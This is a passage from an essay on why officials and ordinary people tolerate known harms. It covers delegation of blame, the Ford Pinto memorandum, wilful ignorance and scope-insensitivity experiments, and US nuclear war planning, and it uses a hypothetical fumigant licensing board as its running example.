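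When A chose the unequal split himself, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from him. When he delegated and B chose it, they took only 1.31 from A and 3.96 from B. Players seem to have expected this, since 17% of the A players delegated when receivers couldn't punish anyone, compared with 56% when they could. Delegating also earned A the most, an average of 5.93 points after punishment, compared with less than five for choosing either split himself.

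Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility that predicts these punishments better than the other theories they tested. A player's share of responsibility is the amount by which her choice raised the probability of the unfair result, divided by the total increase. About 39% of the groups with both delegation and punishment ended with the unequal split, and about 40% of the B players who received the decision chose it. Delegating therefore raised the probability from 39% to 40%, and B's choice raised it from 40% to 100%, which leaves A with about 1/61 of the responsibility. The receivers punished A more than this share implies, taking about a quarter of the points they deducted from the two players from A. If everyone knows that B will choose the unequal split, however, B's choice adds nothing to the probability and A bears all the responsibility. A minister who refers a licence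 application to a committee that always approves such applications would be in that position.

In this experiment, delegation changed who got the blame but hardly affected what receivers got. The unequal split was about as common when A could delegate (39%) as when A had to decide alone (38%). *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports a much larger effect on recipients. "Principals" repeatedly either shared money themselves or hired agents to do it, and recipients got significantly less when agents decided, in many cases close to nothing. Principals could choose among agents, so an agent who shared generously risked losing the work to one who didn't. Similarly, an agency that keeps rehiring consultants who give the advice it wants can get that advice without asking for it.

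### Committed followers

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think choice also explains Milgram's experiments. In "Contesting the 'Nature' of Conformity" (2012), they argue that participants kept giving shocks because they believed in the experiment as a contribution to science. Haslam and Reicher call this engaged followership. Many people instead take the experiments to show that someone under orders stops thinking about what he is doing.

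Their evidence includes the four standard prompts the experimenter used when a participant hesitated, which began with "Please continue" and ended with "You have no other choice, you must go on." Only the last was plainly an order. When Jerry Burger partly repeated the experiment in 2009, every participant who heard the fourth prompt refused to go on. This doesn't prove much by itself, because only people who had already resisted three prompts heard the fourth. In 2014, Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney therefore gave different prompts to different participants, using a milder task in which people had to insult increasingly likeable groups. Appeals to the needs of the experiment worked better than the direct order.

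Many of Milgram's participants sweated, trembled and argued with the experimenter, which doesn't suggest enthusiasm. Haslam and Reicher can reply that people may believe in a cause and hate what it requires of them. Their account also fits Milgram's suggestion that participants who were near the victim began to side with the victim.

If the fumigant board's officials are engaged followers, they see themselves as feeding people and regard ten deaths as a sad but necessary part of that cause. Telling them about the deaths more clearly wouldn't be enough to change their decision. Someone would have to persuade them that the licence doesn't serve the cause, or that the cause isn't worth ten lives.

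### The Pinto memorandum

The Ford Pinto has become the standard example of a company putting a price on its customers' lives. Ford began selling the small car in 1970 with its fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it. In 1977, Mark Dowie's article "Pinto Madness" in *Mother Jones* accused Ford of knowingly selling a firetrap because its own calculations showed that making the car safer would cost too much. His best-known evidence was a 1973 memorandum by two Ford employees, E. S. Grush and C. S. Saunby, which compared the cost of an $11 improvement with the dollar value of the harm it would prevent.

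| | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the improvement** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

By these figures, the improvement would have cost nearly three times its benefit. Most readers think the table shows a company letting 180 people burn to death to save money.

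The legal scholar Gary Schwartz showed in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991) that this reading was mostly wrong. The 12.5 million vehicles were all the cars and light trucks that all manufacturers sold in the United States in a year. The deaths were from fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions. Grush and Saunby wrote the memorandum to argue against a rule proposed by the federal road-safety agency, and they took the $200,000 figure from that agency. They weren't estimating what Ford would have to pay victims in court or designing the Pinto, which had already been on sale for about three years.

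Schwartz still accepted that Ford's designers had known of ways to make the Pinto's tank safer and had rejected them partly because of the cost. In 1981 a California appeal court upheld damages for Richard Grimshaw, who was 13 when a Pinto fire badly burned him. According to its judgment, changes costing $15.30 a car would have protected the tank in rear-end collisions at 34 to 38 miles per hour. This is better evidence of a known and chosen harm than the memorandum, because it concerns the Pinto's designers and the danger that injured Grimshaw.

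Dennis Gioia, who coordinated Ford's recalls in the early 1970s, gave a different account in "Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics" (1992). Reports of burned Pintos reached him among about a hundred other open cases. He had learned to look for faults that occurred often or had an obvious mechanical cause, and the first few fires fitted neither pattern. Even after he had seen a burned-out Pinto, he and his colleagues voted against a recall. He later taught business students that Ford had been obliged to recall the car, but he couldn't remember seeing a serious ethical question in it at the time. Gioia wrote many years later and had an obvious motive to describe himself as unaware rather than callous. But he drove a Pinto himself, which he would hardly have done if he had thought it was a firetrap.

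### The sum at today's value of a life

Grush and Saunby's result depends heavily on valuing a death at $200,000. The safety agency reached this figure in 1972 by adding up what a death costs society, including $173,300 for lost production and only $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering. Schelling's value of a statistical life is based on what people would pay for their own safety. It is usually much larger because people want to stay alive for reasons other than their future output.

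The US Department of Transportation, which includes the safety agency, set its value of a statistical life at $13.7 million for 2024. Consumer prices in 2024 were about 7.1 times as high as in 1973. The table below gives the sum in 2024 dollars, first with the old values adjusted only for inflation and then with the department's value for each death.

| | Old values, adjusted for inflation | Deaths at $13.7 million each |
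|---|---|---|
| 180 deaths | $254 million | $2,466 million |
| 180 injuries | $85 million | $85 million |
| 2,100 vehicles | $10 million | $10 million |
| **Total benefit** | **$350 million** | **$2,562 million** |
| **Cost of the improvement** | **$972 million** | **$972 million** |

At the modern value of a life, the improvement is worth about 2.6 times its cost, even though the value of a serious burn in the second column is still very low. The improvement is worth more than it costs if a life is valued at more than about $4.9 million in 2024 dollars.

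It may be unfair to judge people in 1973 by what Americans will pay for safety today. Real output per head is now about 2.4 times what it was then, and richer people spend more on safety. If the value of a life has risen in step with output, the 1973 equivalent of $13.7 million would be about $5.7 million in 2024 dollars. At that value, the improvement would still have been worth making, but only just, and a modest error in the estimate of 180 deaths could reverse that conclusion. Someone could therefore have opposed the rule in good faith, which is what a defender of Ford needs to show. This argument doesn't justify using the government's $200,000 figure without asking what it measured.

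People also tend to punish a company for weighing lives against costs at all. In "Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?" (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi asked nearly 500 people eligible for jury service to judge imaginary car makers. They were inclined to punish a company that had done this analysis, and they awarded larger damages against one that had put a higher value on life. Viscusi thought the higher value gave jurors a larger number to start from. A company that expects this treatment has a good reason not to record the analysis, or not to do it, so punishing open trade-offs may lead organisations to choose ignorance.

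### Whose lives the officials answer for

The fumigant board can offer a defence that Ford couldn't. Its job is to serve its own country's citizens, and the ten handlers live in another country. Many people think that officials owe more to their own citizens because those citizens pay for the government and have to obey it. The philosopher Robert Goodin gives a different reason in "What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?" (1988). He argues that everyone has duties to everyone else, but that people carry them out better if each state looks after a particular group, just as a hospital assigns each patient to a doctor.

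Goodin's argument supports less partiality than officials might like. If a state can't or won't protect its people, the duty to protect them falls to others, just as a hospital's other doctors would have to take over the patients of a doctor who disappeared. He also points out that governments must sometimes treat foreigners better than citizens. For example, a government may flood its own citizens' land to build a dam if it compensates them, but it may not flood a neighbour's. Partiality is easier to defend when a government is deciding whom to help than when it is deciding whom to harm. A board that licenses the export of a poison contributes to harm, though it can reply that the handlers' own government allows the import and that their country gets some of the grain.

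Partiality also can't explain a failure to respond to the number of deaths. Suppose the board counts each foreign death as a tenth of a domestic one. If the analysts correct their estimate from 10 foreign deaths to 1,000, the harm goes from the equivalent of one domestic death to the equivalent of 100, which is still a hundredfold increase. In the earlier formula, partiality multiplies n^a by a constant, which lowers the weight of every death toll but leaves the elasticity a unchanged.

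Outsiders can sometimes work out how partial a board is from what it refuses to pay for. Suppose masks would cost $10 a year for each of the million handlers, or $10 million in total, and would prevent five of the ten deaths. The department would value five American lives at $68.5 million. If the board refuses to require masks because of their cost, it is giving a foreign life less than about a seventh of the weight of an American one. Some officials might defend that ratio in public, but others would probably be surprised to learn they had applied it.

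The board could get a similar result without admitting to any partiality by basing the value of the handlers' lives on their own willingness to pay for safety. Poor farm workers can't pay much, so this method would assign their lives a low value. American agencies avoid this problem at home by using the same value for rich and poor citizens. In the 1990s, economists writing for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a United Nations body, valued deaths in poor countries far below deaths in rich ones, and several governments objected strongly.

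### Telling choice from blindness

Someone who has merely overlooked a harm won't pay to avoid learning about it. In *The (In)Elasticity of Moral Ignorance*, Serra-Garcia and Szech (2022) tested whether people would pay to stay ignorant. Each participant had an envelope that was equally likely to contain a $10 donation to a malaria charity or nothing. Participants could give the envelope to the charity or take $2.50 for themselves, and they could open it before deciding. Serra-Garcia and Szech varied the price of opening it from a $2 charge to a $2 reward.

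Their model shows why a selfish person might pay to keep the envelope closed. If she leaves it closed, she takes the $2.50 and enjoys it fully. If she opens it, half the time it is empty and she enjoys the money just as much. The other half of the time she takes the money knowing that she has denied the charity $10, and guilt reduces its value to β × $2.50, where β is less than 1. Opening the envelope therefore costs her, on average,

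½ × (2.50 − 2.50β) = 1.25 × (1 − β)

If guilt would take away 40% of her enjoyment, β is 0.6 and she will pay up to 50 cents not to know.

Online workers in the experiment paid an average of 40 cents to stay ignorant. When the envelope might contain $10 for themselves instead of the charity, they paid 83 cents to look inside, so they understood that information could be useful. But in the charity version, participants from a university pool in Karlsruhe paid an average of 38 cents to know. Wilful ignorance is evidently common in some groups and not in others, so a board of officials may not behave like the American online workers in this study.

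Small changes in price also moved the share of people who opened the envelope by 33 to 41 percentage points. Telling participants that more than 70% of people thought it wrong to take the money without looking had no significant effect on how many looked. Rewarding an agency's officials for reading the hospital reports might therefore work better than reminding them that they should.

Officials rarely spend money to avoid learning about a harm, but they can give up other things to avoid it. A board might turn down a free study, ask for a spoken briefing instead of a written one, or close the office that collects reports of poisonings. Each step is hard to explain if the board has no idea of the harm, although an honest board might also close an office to save money.

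Another test is whether people act differently once they learn of the harm. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), an analysis of experiments with 6,531 participants, found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid this information than when everyone received it. If the whole difference comes from those who avoided it, the information would have changed the choices of about 39% of them (15.6 divided by 40). The other 61% would have chosen the same way regardless, and many of them were presumably selfish people who didn't need ignorance as an excuse.

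If a board withdraws the licence after being told of the deaths, it either hadn't known about them or had been avoiding the knowledge. If it keeps the licence in place, it may have chosen the harm, but numbness or divided responsibility could also lead to that decision. This test works best together with a record of when the board sought information about the harm. *Inconvenient Truths* (2014) found that people avoided information more when acting fairly would cost them more, while the size of the benefit to others made little difference. Officials who simply overlook a harm should do so as often when a safer product is cheap as when it is expensive. If the board asks for the hospital reports only in years when it has a cheap substitute for the fumigant, it probably has a good idea of what they contain.

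## Whether people and officials are really insensitive to numbers

Psychic numbing can explain the fumigant board's vote only if people's concern grows too slowly with the number of deaths. Economists began to argue over this after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. The damages depended partly on what wildlife was worth to Americans who would never see it, and surveying them was the obvious way to find out.

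### Birds and the scope test

In 1993 William Desvousges and his colleagues published a survey of visitors to shopping malls in Atlanta. They explained that migrating birds were dying in open ponds of waste oil, and asked what people would pay to cover the ponds with nets. Some read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, some 20,000 and some 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, which gives an elasticity of about 0.02. *Beyond ordinal scales*, a paper on animal welfare in policy analysis, treats the survey as the classic example of scope insensitivity. Kahneman suggested that everyone had pictured one exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers and based their answer on that image.

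Exxon had paid for the survey, and critics gave a less damning explanation for its result. The questionnaire also told people that the nets would save much less than 1%, less than 1%, or about 2% of the bird population. Someone who cares more about the survival of a species than about each bird would see little difference between those figures.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which was writing the US rules on damages, asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether anyone should trust such surveys. The panel's 1993 report accepted them as a starting point for a court, but put the burden of proof on the people who design them. One of its demands became known as the scope test, in which researchers ask one group to value a smaller version of a good and another group to value a larger version. The survey fails if the two groups' answers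 do not differ adequately.

Richard Carson, who had led Alaska's survey of the Exxon Valdez spill, replied in 1997 that people usually do respond to scope in well-made surveys. He had collected more than thirty scope tests, and in most of them people offered to pay significantly more for the larger good. He blamed the failures on vague descriptions, hurried interviews and promises that respondents didn't believe.

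Even if Carson is right about this, people could still be badly insensitive, because a survey passes the usual test if people reliably value the larger good more, by any amount. At an elasticity of 0.2, people will pay 2.5 times as much for a good a hundred times as large, and a survey of reasonable size would easily detect that difference. Arrow, Solow and their colleagues later explained that they had meant the response should be adequate, not just detectable, but most published tests don't report enough for a reader to judge adequacy. Recent surveys still give mixed results. In *The value of health and well-being from a societal perspective*, a Dutch survey, people offered more for a broader kind of benefit, but the amount they offered for gains in health alone was not significantly related to the size of the gain.

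When people are spending their own money, their response can be adequate without being proportional to the number at stake. A household that would give $80 to save 2,000 birds can't be expected to find $8,000 to save 200,000. Officials have less of an excuse for not responding proportionally, since they have a much larger budget and the thousandth death they prevent matters as much as the first.

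### One named child

The claim that a single named victim gets more help than a crowd has replicated less well than the claim about birds. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) found that people gave more after reading the story of Rokia, a seven-year-old from Mali, than after reading statistics. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) repeated the experiment with hypothetical donations and found that the story made no measurable difference.

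Maier and colleagues also reanalysed a 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley, which combined 41 results and found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. A correlation of that size would account for only a quarter of one per cent of the variation in help. After Maier and colleagues corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive results, the correlation fell to 0.002. The largest study in the set, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004.

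Dull appeals don't seem to explain the failures. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 people, in which identifying a child made people feel more but not give more. In one study, a letter from parents about their child's cancer drew smaller pledges than a plain description of the hospital's work.

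Kogut and Ritov's finding that one pictured child attracts more money than eight also failed to replicate in a study of 2,003 Americans. Participants imagined having $5 to give. They offered around $3 on average and felt about equally distressed whether the appeal was for one child or eight. They offered less when the researchers described the children as Russian, so the measure could detect a difference in concern. Many people offered the full $5, so the limit may have hidden some generosity towards the eight.

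Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne proposed in 2011 that compassion collapses because people suppress it. The collapse would then be more like a choice than numbness, since people who expect to be asked for money have a reason not to feel too much. In their experiment, 120 participants felt less compassion for eight children from Darfur than for one, but only if they expected to be asked to donate.

In *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022) repeated this with 1,177 people and the original materials. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they had been told to expect a donation request. The amounts they gave to eight children and to one didn't differ significantly. These results are evidence against the collapse, and Slovic, who did most to publicise it, was one of the researchers.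 They are weaker evidence against Cameron and Payne's explanation, because the two conditions hardly differed in how many people expected a request. About 59% of those who had heard nothing about donating expected one, compared with 67% of those who had been told.

The main result on the other side comes from *Helping one or helping many?* (2019), a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants. On average, people were less willing to help larger groups and gave them less. But if disappointing results went unpublished here, as they did in the neighbouring literature on identified victims, that average overstates the effect. The meta-analysis also provides evidence against numbed feeling as the cause. Larger groups reduced the pleasure people expected from giving and their sense that a gift would achieve anything, while the effect on empathic concern was not significant. A donor may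 think $5 is too little to make a difference, but the eight officials can't say that about refusing the licence, which would prevent all ten deaths from that product.

Outside the laboratory, donors don't seem to give less to groups. In *The Compassion Fade Effect*, Meier examined nearly 30,000 appeals on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe. Each additional person in the profile photograph was associated with about 1% more donations and $25 more in total, up to six people. Beyond six, giving declined. The average appeal raised about $3,500, so moving from one person to six would add about 4%, an elasticity of roughly 0.02. That is about the same as for the birds, but the comparison is loose because a photograph of a family of six may accompany an appeal for one sick child, and appeals showing more people may differ in other ways.

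### Lives saved out of how many?

Numbing also predicts that people will value saving a fixed number of lives less when more people are in danger, as the Oregon students did when they preferred to send clean water to small refugee camps. In *Numbing or sensitization?* (2021), Ziano, Xiao and colleagues repeated two such experiments from the 1997 paper, with 4,799 British and American participants in five rounds.

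One experiment replicated twice, with a slightly larger effect than the original the first time. The other produced the opposite result all three times, as people preferred to save lives when those lives made up a smaller share of those at risk. Both experiments held the number of lives saved constant, so neither measured whether concern grows with that number. They show that the preference for saving a large proportion depends on how a researcher asks the question. Ziano and colleagues list several possible reasons, including whether people judge the options together or separately, but they couldn't settle on one.

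They did not repeat the grant experiment, so its result still rests on a single group of students.

### What survives

Compassion fade and the special pull of one named victim (the identifiable victim effect) now look doubtful as general rules. But the failed replications don't show that people respond properly to numbers, since offering $3 for one child and $3 for eight means an elasticity of about zero. Maier and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and suggest treating the identifiable victim effect as a case of scope insensitivity.

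Donations are a poor measure of how someone would spend a public budget. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, came closer to measuring this by asking 25 people in Britain to imagine they were a government minister with up to £100,000 for each of twelve flood-protection projects. They allotted an average of £13,175 for one life in Britain, £2,972 per life for five lives, £721 per life for thirty-two, and £7.04 per life for 10,812.

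The total spent rose from £13,175 to about £76,000 while the number of lives rose nearly 11,000-fold, an elasticity of about 0.19. The £100,000 limit explains part of this weak response at the top of the range. It can't explain the fall in spending per life between one life and thirty-two, because at most three of the 25 people reached the limit for any project in that range and the elasticity was no higher (about 0.16). These "ministers" also spent around 15% more on projects in Britain than abroad, but their elasticity was nearly the same in both places, as we would expect if partiality and scope insensitivity are separate.

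The participants also read headlines about people in danger while lying in a brain scanner. Responses in some brain regions weakened as the number of people at risk in Britain grew. When the people at risk were foreigners, the responses rose and then fell. Responses to possible losses of money rose with the amount. With 25 participants, this evidence is suggestive at best. If it holds up, people can feel less as the number at risk grows and still spend more, so a fall in compassion would be a poor predictor of what an official will do.

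### What officials would pay

In 2021 the Office of Evaluation Sciences' project *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact* examined this question among 192 employees of 22 US federal agencies who produce, interpret or act on evidence about programmes. Most held senior grades. Toma and Bell (2024) report the results in *Understanding and increasing policymakers' sensitivity to program impact*.

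Each official read about six invented programmes, such as a community service for people with Alzheimer's disease. A single sentence described the programme, and three bullet points gave the features that determined its impact:

- how many people it would reach
- whether its measured effect was on the final goal, such as enrolling in a health group, or only on a step towards it, such as clicking on an advertisement for the group
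- how long the effect would last

Toma and Bell varied these features at random and multiplied them together to get the person-years of benefit. For example, a programme might reach a million people and make 10% of them click on an advertisement who would not have done so otherwise. If one in a hundred of those goes on to enrol, and the effect lasts a year, the impact is

1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 1 = 1,000 person-years

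The best version of each programme had 1,000 times the impact of the worst. Officials chose the highest cost at which they would fund the version they saw, with options from under $1,000 to $1 billion. A representative sample of 500 Americans later did the same task.

| Elasticity of valuations | Officials | Public |
|---|---|---|
| To overall impact | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| To the number of people reached | 0.24 | 0.32 |
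| To how long the effect lasts | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| To the type of outcome | 0.23 | 0.08 |

At an elasticity of 0.33, officials would pay about twice as much for ten times the impact, and about ten times as much for a thousand times the impact. Overall, they look more sensitive than the public, but the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.147). For the number of people reached, which matters most for the fumigant board, their elasticity was slightly lower than the public's. If the board's elasticity were 0.24, correcting the forecast from 10 deaths to 1,000 would triple what it is willing to pay for safety.

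Toma and Bell also found large differences between officials. The most sensitive quarter valued programmes almost in proportion to their impact, while the least sensitive quarter hardly responded to impact. However, each official made only six valuations, so some were probably in the top or bottom quarter by chance.

Only 13% of the people invited took part, and many of them knew that the researchers had picked them for their interest in evidence. That probably made the officials look more sensitive than their colleagues are. But they were also giving a first impression of a programme that didn't exist, whereas a real funding decision can take months and involve several people. Markus Goldstein, an economist who reviewed the study in the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, adds that the study left out politics. We can't tell from this whether the true figure for real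 decisions is above or below 0.33, though it would take a great deal of deliberation to raise it to 1.

### Why officials undervalue large effects

Toma and Bell think the officials were unsure how to turn a description of impact into a sum of money, rather than numb. In their model, an official starts from a sum that seems normal and moves only part of the way towards the sum that the evidence implies.

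Suppose her normal sum is the median valuation of $3 million, and she moves only a third of the way from it towards what a programme deserves, measured on a logarithmic scale. A programme that deserves $3 billion is three tenfold steps above the normal sum, but she moves up only one step and gives it $30 million, a hundredth of what it deserves. If a programme deserves $3,000, she moves down one step of three and gives it $300,000, which is a hundred times what it deserves.

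When officials don't know what the numbers imply, their answers look the same on a graph as Slovic's flattening curve, but the remedy is different. Doing the arithmetic for an official will not make her feel more for the thousandth victim, but it might change her answer if she hadn't understood the numbers. So Toma and Bell tried two aids. One put two versions of the same programme side by side. The other, an "impact calculator", converted each possible price into dollars per person helped per year, using only facts the official already had.

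| Elasticity to overall impact | Officials | Public |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Side by side | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Impact calculator | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Both aids together | not tested | 0.60 |

With either aid, officials would pay three to four times as much for ten times the impact, compared with twice as much without one. Members of the public with better number skills were also more sensitive, as were officials judging programmes in their own field. Another 250 people were asked what ought to happen, and they typically answered that a programme with ten times the impact deserves ten times the money. Most people therefore seem to fall short of a standard they accept.

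An official who sees two nearly identical programmes on one screen may guess that the researchers want her to respond to the difference. Toma and Bell reply that using the aid to give a more sensitive answer is the effect they were looking for. That is reasonable if agencies only want better answers, but the possibility of such guessing makes it harder to infer what was wrong with the unaided answers. Even with an aid, officials' answers fell well short of being proportional to the programmes' size. The remaining insensitivity could reflect further confusion, numbed feeling or a considered preference, such as a wish to launch something new whatever its size.

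### What an aid would do for the board

The aids worked mostly by lowering what officials would pay for weak programmes, while valuations of the best programmes barely changed. This helps an agency divide a fixed budget, because it frees money for better projects. But if the fumigant board's staff compared its licence with one for a product that kills 1,000 people a year, ten deaths could start to seem acceptable. Comparing the current licence with the same licence plus compulsory masks would be more useful, because it would show what the board could still change.

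Asking people about one person first can also make them pay more attention to numbers. Moche and colleagues asked Americans to imagine giving money for Christmas presents for 20 children from poor families. Those asked only about the 20 children offered $47 on average, while those who first said what they would give for one child offered $90. A board could try this by deciding what it would spend to prevent one handler's death before it sees the forecast. If it was then unwilling to spend ten times as much to prevent ten deaths, it would have to explain why.

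People don't seem to learn from these aids. Officials who had already used one were no more sensitive to numbers when they later judged programmes without it. A training day is therefore unlikely to help, and the comparison or calculation has to be in the papers for each decision. This gives whoever prepares the papers a good deal of influence. A calculator that counts tonnes of grain saved per dollar but leaves out deaths abroad would make the board more sensitive to the amount of grain saved, but not to the number of deaths. Toma and Bell similarly warn that people put more weight on whatever an aid makes easy to judge, whether or not it matters most.

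### Which evidence moves officials

Officials may respond to the size of an effect without asking whether the effect is real. In November 2025 the People Lab, a research group at Harvard, asked 1,713 employees of American cities and counties to compare pairs of invented programmes to reduce evictions, youth crime or staff burnout, and to say which they would recommend. A table gave fifteen facts about each programme, and the researchers varied these facts at random. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports how much each fact affected the recommendations.

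| Change in the description | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 percentage points |
| Favourable politics instead of unfavourable | +8.9 |
| Low cost instead of high | +5.7 |
| Statistically significant result instead of insignificant | +4.2 |
| 5,000 people in the evaluation instead of 20 | +3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of a focus group | +2.2 (not significant) |

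The 28 points are consistent with Toma and Bell, because participants saw two programmes side by side, the arrangement that made federal officials more sensitive, and only had to prefer a large effect to none. Nobody asked them how much more a programme was worth if it helped ten times as many people. The response rate was only 0.7%.

Participants gave a large effect as much weight when it came from a focus group as when it came from a randomised experiment, which should worry an agency. They even rated a programme's evidence as more trustworthy when the effect was large. If the fumigant's maker submits a flimsy study that finds huge savings of grain, a board that thinks like this will give it as much weight as a careful one. The board may also dismiss a sound study that finds a small risk to each handler, although a small risk to a million people can kill many of them.

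The wording mattered too. In the eviction example, the rate fell from 6% to 5.7%, which is a fall of 0.3 percentage points, or of 5%. Spohn and colleagues found that people were over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they read the effect as a percentage change. The analysts' correction from 10 deaths to 1,000 among a million handlers is a rise of 0.099 percentage points, or a hundredfold increase. Both figures are correct, but the board is less likely to be concerned if an analyst reports only the first.

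### Does cost-benefit analysis correct the bias?

Agencies differ widely in how much they will pay to save a life. If they followed analyses that give every life the same fixed value, they would all stop paying for safety at about the same cost per life. In 1995 Tammy Tengs and her colleagues compared more than 500 measures for saving lives in the United States. The median cost of saving a year of life was $19,000 for medical measures and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances. Among regulators, the median was $23,000 for the Federal Aviation Administration and $7.6 million for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), about 330 times as much.

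Tengs and John Graham then looked at the 185 measures for which they had national figures. These cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 56,700 lives. They calculated that dividing the same money better could have saved about 60,000 more.

Scope insensitivity would produce some spread of this kind. If the total that regulators will spend rises as n^0.33, spending per life falls as n^(−0.67). But to explain a 330-fold gap, the typical aviation rule would have to save nearly 6,000 times as many people as the typical environmental one, which is hard to believe. The law is a better explanation for much of the gap. Congress has told some agencies to weigh costs and forbidden others to do so, including the EPA when it sets national air quality standards.

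The spread is also smaller than it looks. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman objected that most of the environmental rules in Tengs and Graham's comparison had never taken effect, so there was much less money to reallocate than the comparison implied. Discounting also makes protection against cancer look expensive, because the deaths it prevents would occur decades later. At 5% a year, a life saved in thirty years counts for less than a quarter of a life saved today.

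The clean-up of toxic waste sites is a clearer case of officials ignoring numbers, because they were following a rule. James Hamilton and Viscusi studied 150 sites in *Calculating Risks?* (1999). The EPA decided whether a site needed cleaning mainly from the risk to one heavily exposed person, and the result of that test was the same whether ten people lived nearby or ten thousand. Hamilton and Viscusi estimated that about 95% of the spending prevented less than 1% of the expected cancers. Such a test has an elasticity of zero even if the officials applying it are sensitive to numbers. Frick's view that a policy must be justifiable to each person at risk gives the test some support, although Frick would be unlikely to defend spending so much on risks that small.

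Formal analysis would help the fumigant's handlers less than it helps Americans. Under American guidance from 2003, which the White House restored in 2025, agencies should focus on costs and benefits to people in the United States and report effects abroad separately. For analyses that do cover people abroad, *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* includes one set of estimates that lowers the value of a statistical life in low-income countries by about 1.5% for each 1% that income is lower, but never below twenty times average income. At the lower value, the jobs and the grain might outweigh even 1,000 deaths.

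## What the records of four decisions show about knowledge and intent

Unlike volunteers in an experiment, who usually know that no one will die because of their answers, the officials in the following cases had no such assurance. Many of their papers survive. The questions for each case are who knew of the harm, what words they used for it, who could have stopped it, whether anyone thought the choice was theirs, and what eventually changed it. In the last case, included as a contrast, the official in charge refused to let the harm happen.

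### The American plan for nuclear war

In the spring of 1961, Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst advising the Defense Department, drafted a question that the White House sent to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in President Kennedy's name. The question was how many people would die in the Soviet Union and China if the military carried out its plans for general nuclear war. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, Ellsberg (2009) recalls that Air Force planners had told him nobody had ever worked this out, and that he hoped to embarrass the Chiefs. They answered within about a week that the attack would kill 275 million people within hours and 325 million within six months. When he asked about the rest of the world, the total came to roughly 600 million, including at least 100 million people in mostly neutral countries such as Finland, Austria and India.

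The worldwide total comes from Ellsberg's memory, but other records support the scale of his figures for the Soviet Union and China. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) describes a study that President Eisenhower heard in 1958. The Archive also reports estimates that the journalist Fred Kaplan found in an admiral's files. The Archive's blog, Unredacted (2011), gives figures from the Chiefs' June 1961 report on a possible war over Berlin.

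| Estimate | Where people would die | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 study | Soviet Union, China and their allies | 196 million |
| 1961 plan, only the forces on alert | Soviet Union and China | 175 million |
| 1961 plan, all forces | Soviet Union and China | 285 million |
| June 1961 report, all forces | Soviet Union and China | 212 million |

In 1955 the expected toll had been about 15 million. Slovic treats the increase to more than 200 million as an example of numbness to huge losses of life. But *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, by Slovic and Lin, quotes Ellsberg as saying there was "no new judgment of the necessity" for the increase. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers, was replacing its atomic bombs with far more powerful hydrogen bombs and aiming them at much the same growing list of targets.

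Both presidents knew what the plan would do. After the 1958 briefing, Eisenhower said there was "a human limit" to the devastation people could endure. When his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, reported on the finished plan in 1960, Eisenhower told an aide that it frightened the devil out of him, but he still approved the plan. Kennedy remarked after a briefing, probably in July 1961, "And we call ourselves the human race," but he kept the plan in force for another year.

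The planners often used mild language. In the 1950s they called the unplanned destruction around a target a "bonus". But the Chiefs could be blunt. In September 1961 their chairman, Lyman Lemnitzer, briefed Kennedy from a text titled *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961). It said that an attack on military targets alone would still cause "many millions" of casualties, and that sparing the cities had "little practical meaning as a humanitarian measure." According to the National Security Archive (2018), official estimates put Soviet deaths at 70 million if the United States attacked both cities and military targets, and at 55 million if it attacked only military targets. The two figures may rest on different assumptions, but if they are comparable, the Chiefs were dismissing a difference of 15 million lives, as many as the whole 1955 plan would have taken. This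 is better evidence of numbing than the growth in the toll, because the Chiefs were comparing two options and the number of lives saved looked small to them beside the total.

Deaths had little influence on the plan's design, which started from the probability of destroying each target. If one weapon destroys a target with probability p, then n independent weapons destroy it with probability

D = 1 − (1 − p)^n, so n = ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − p)

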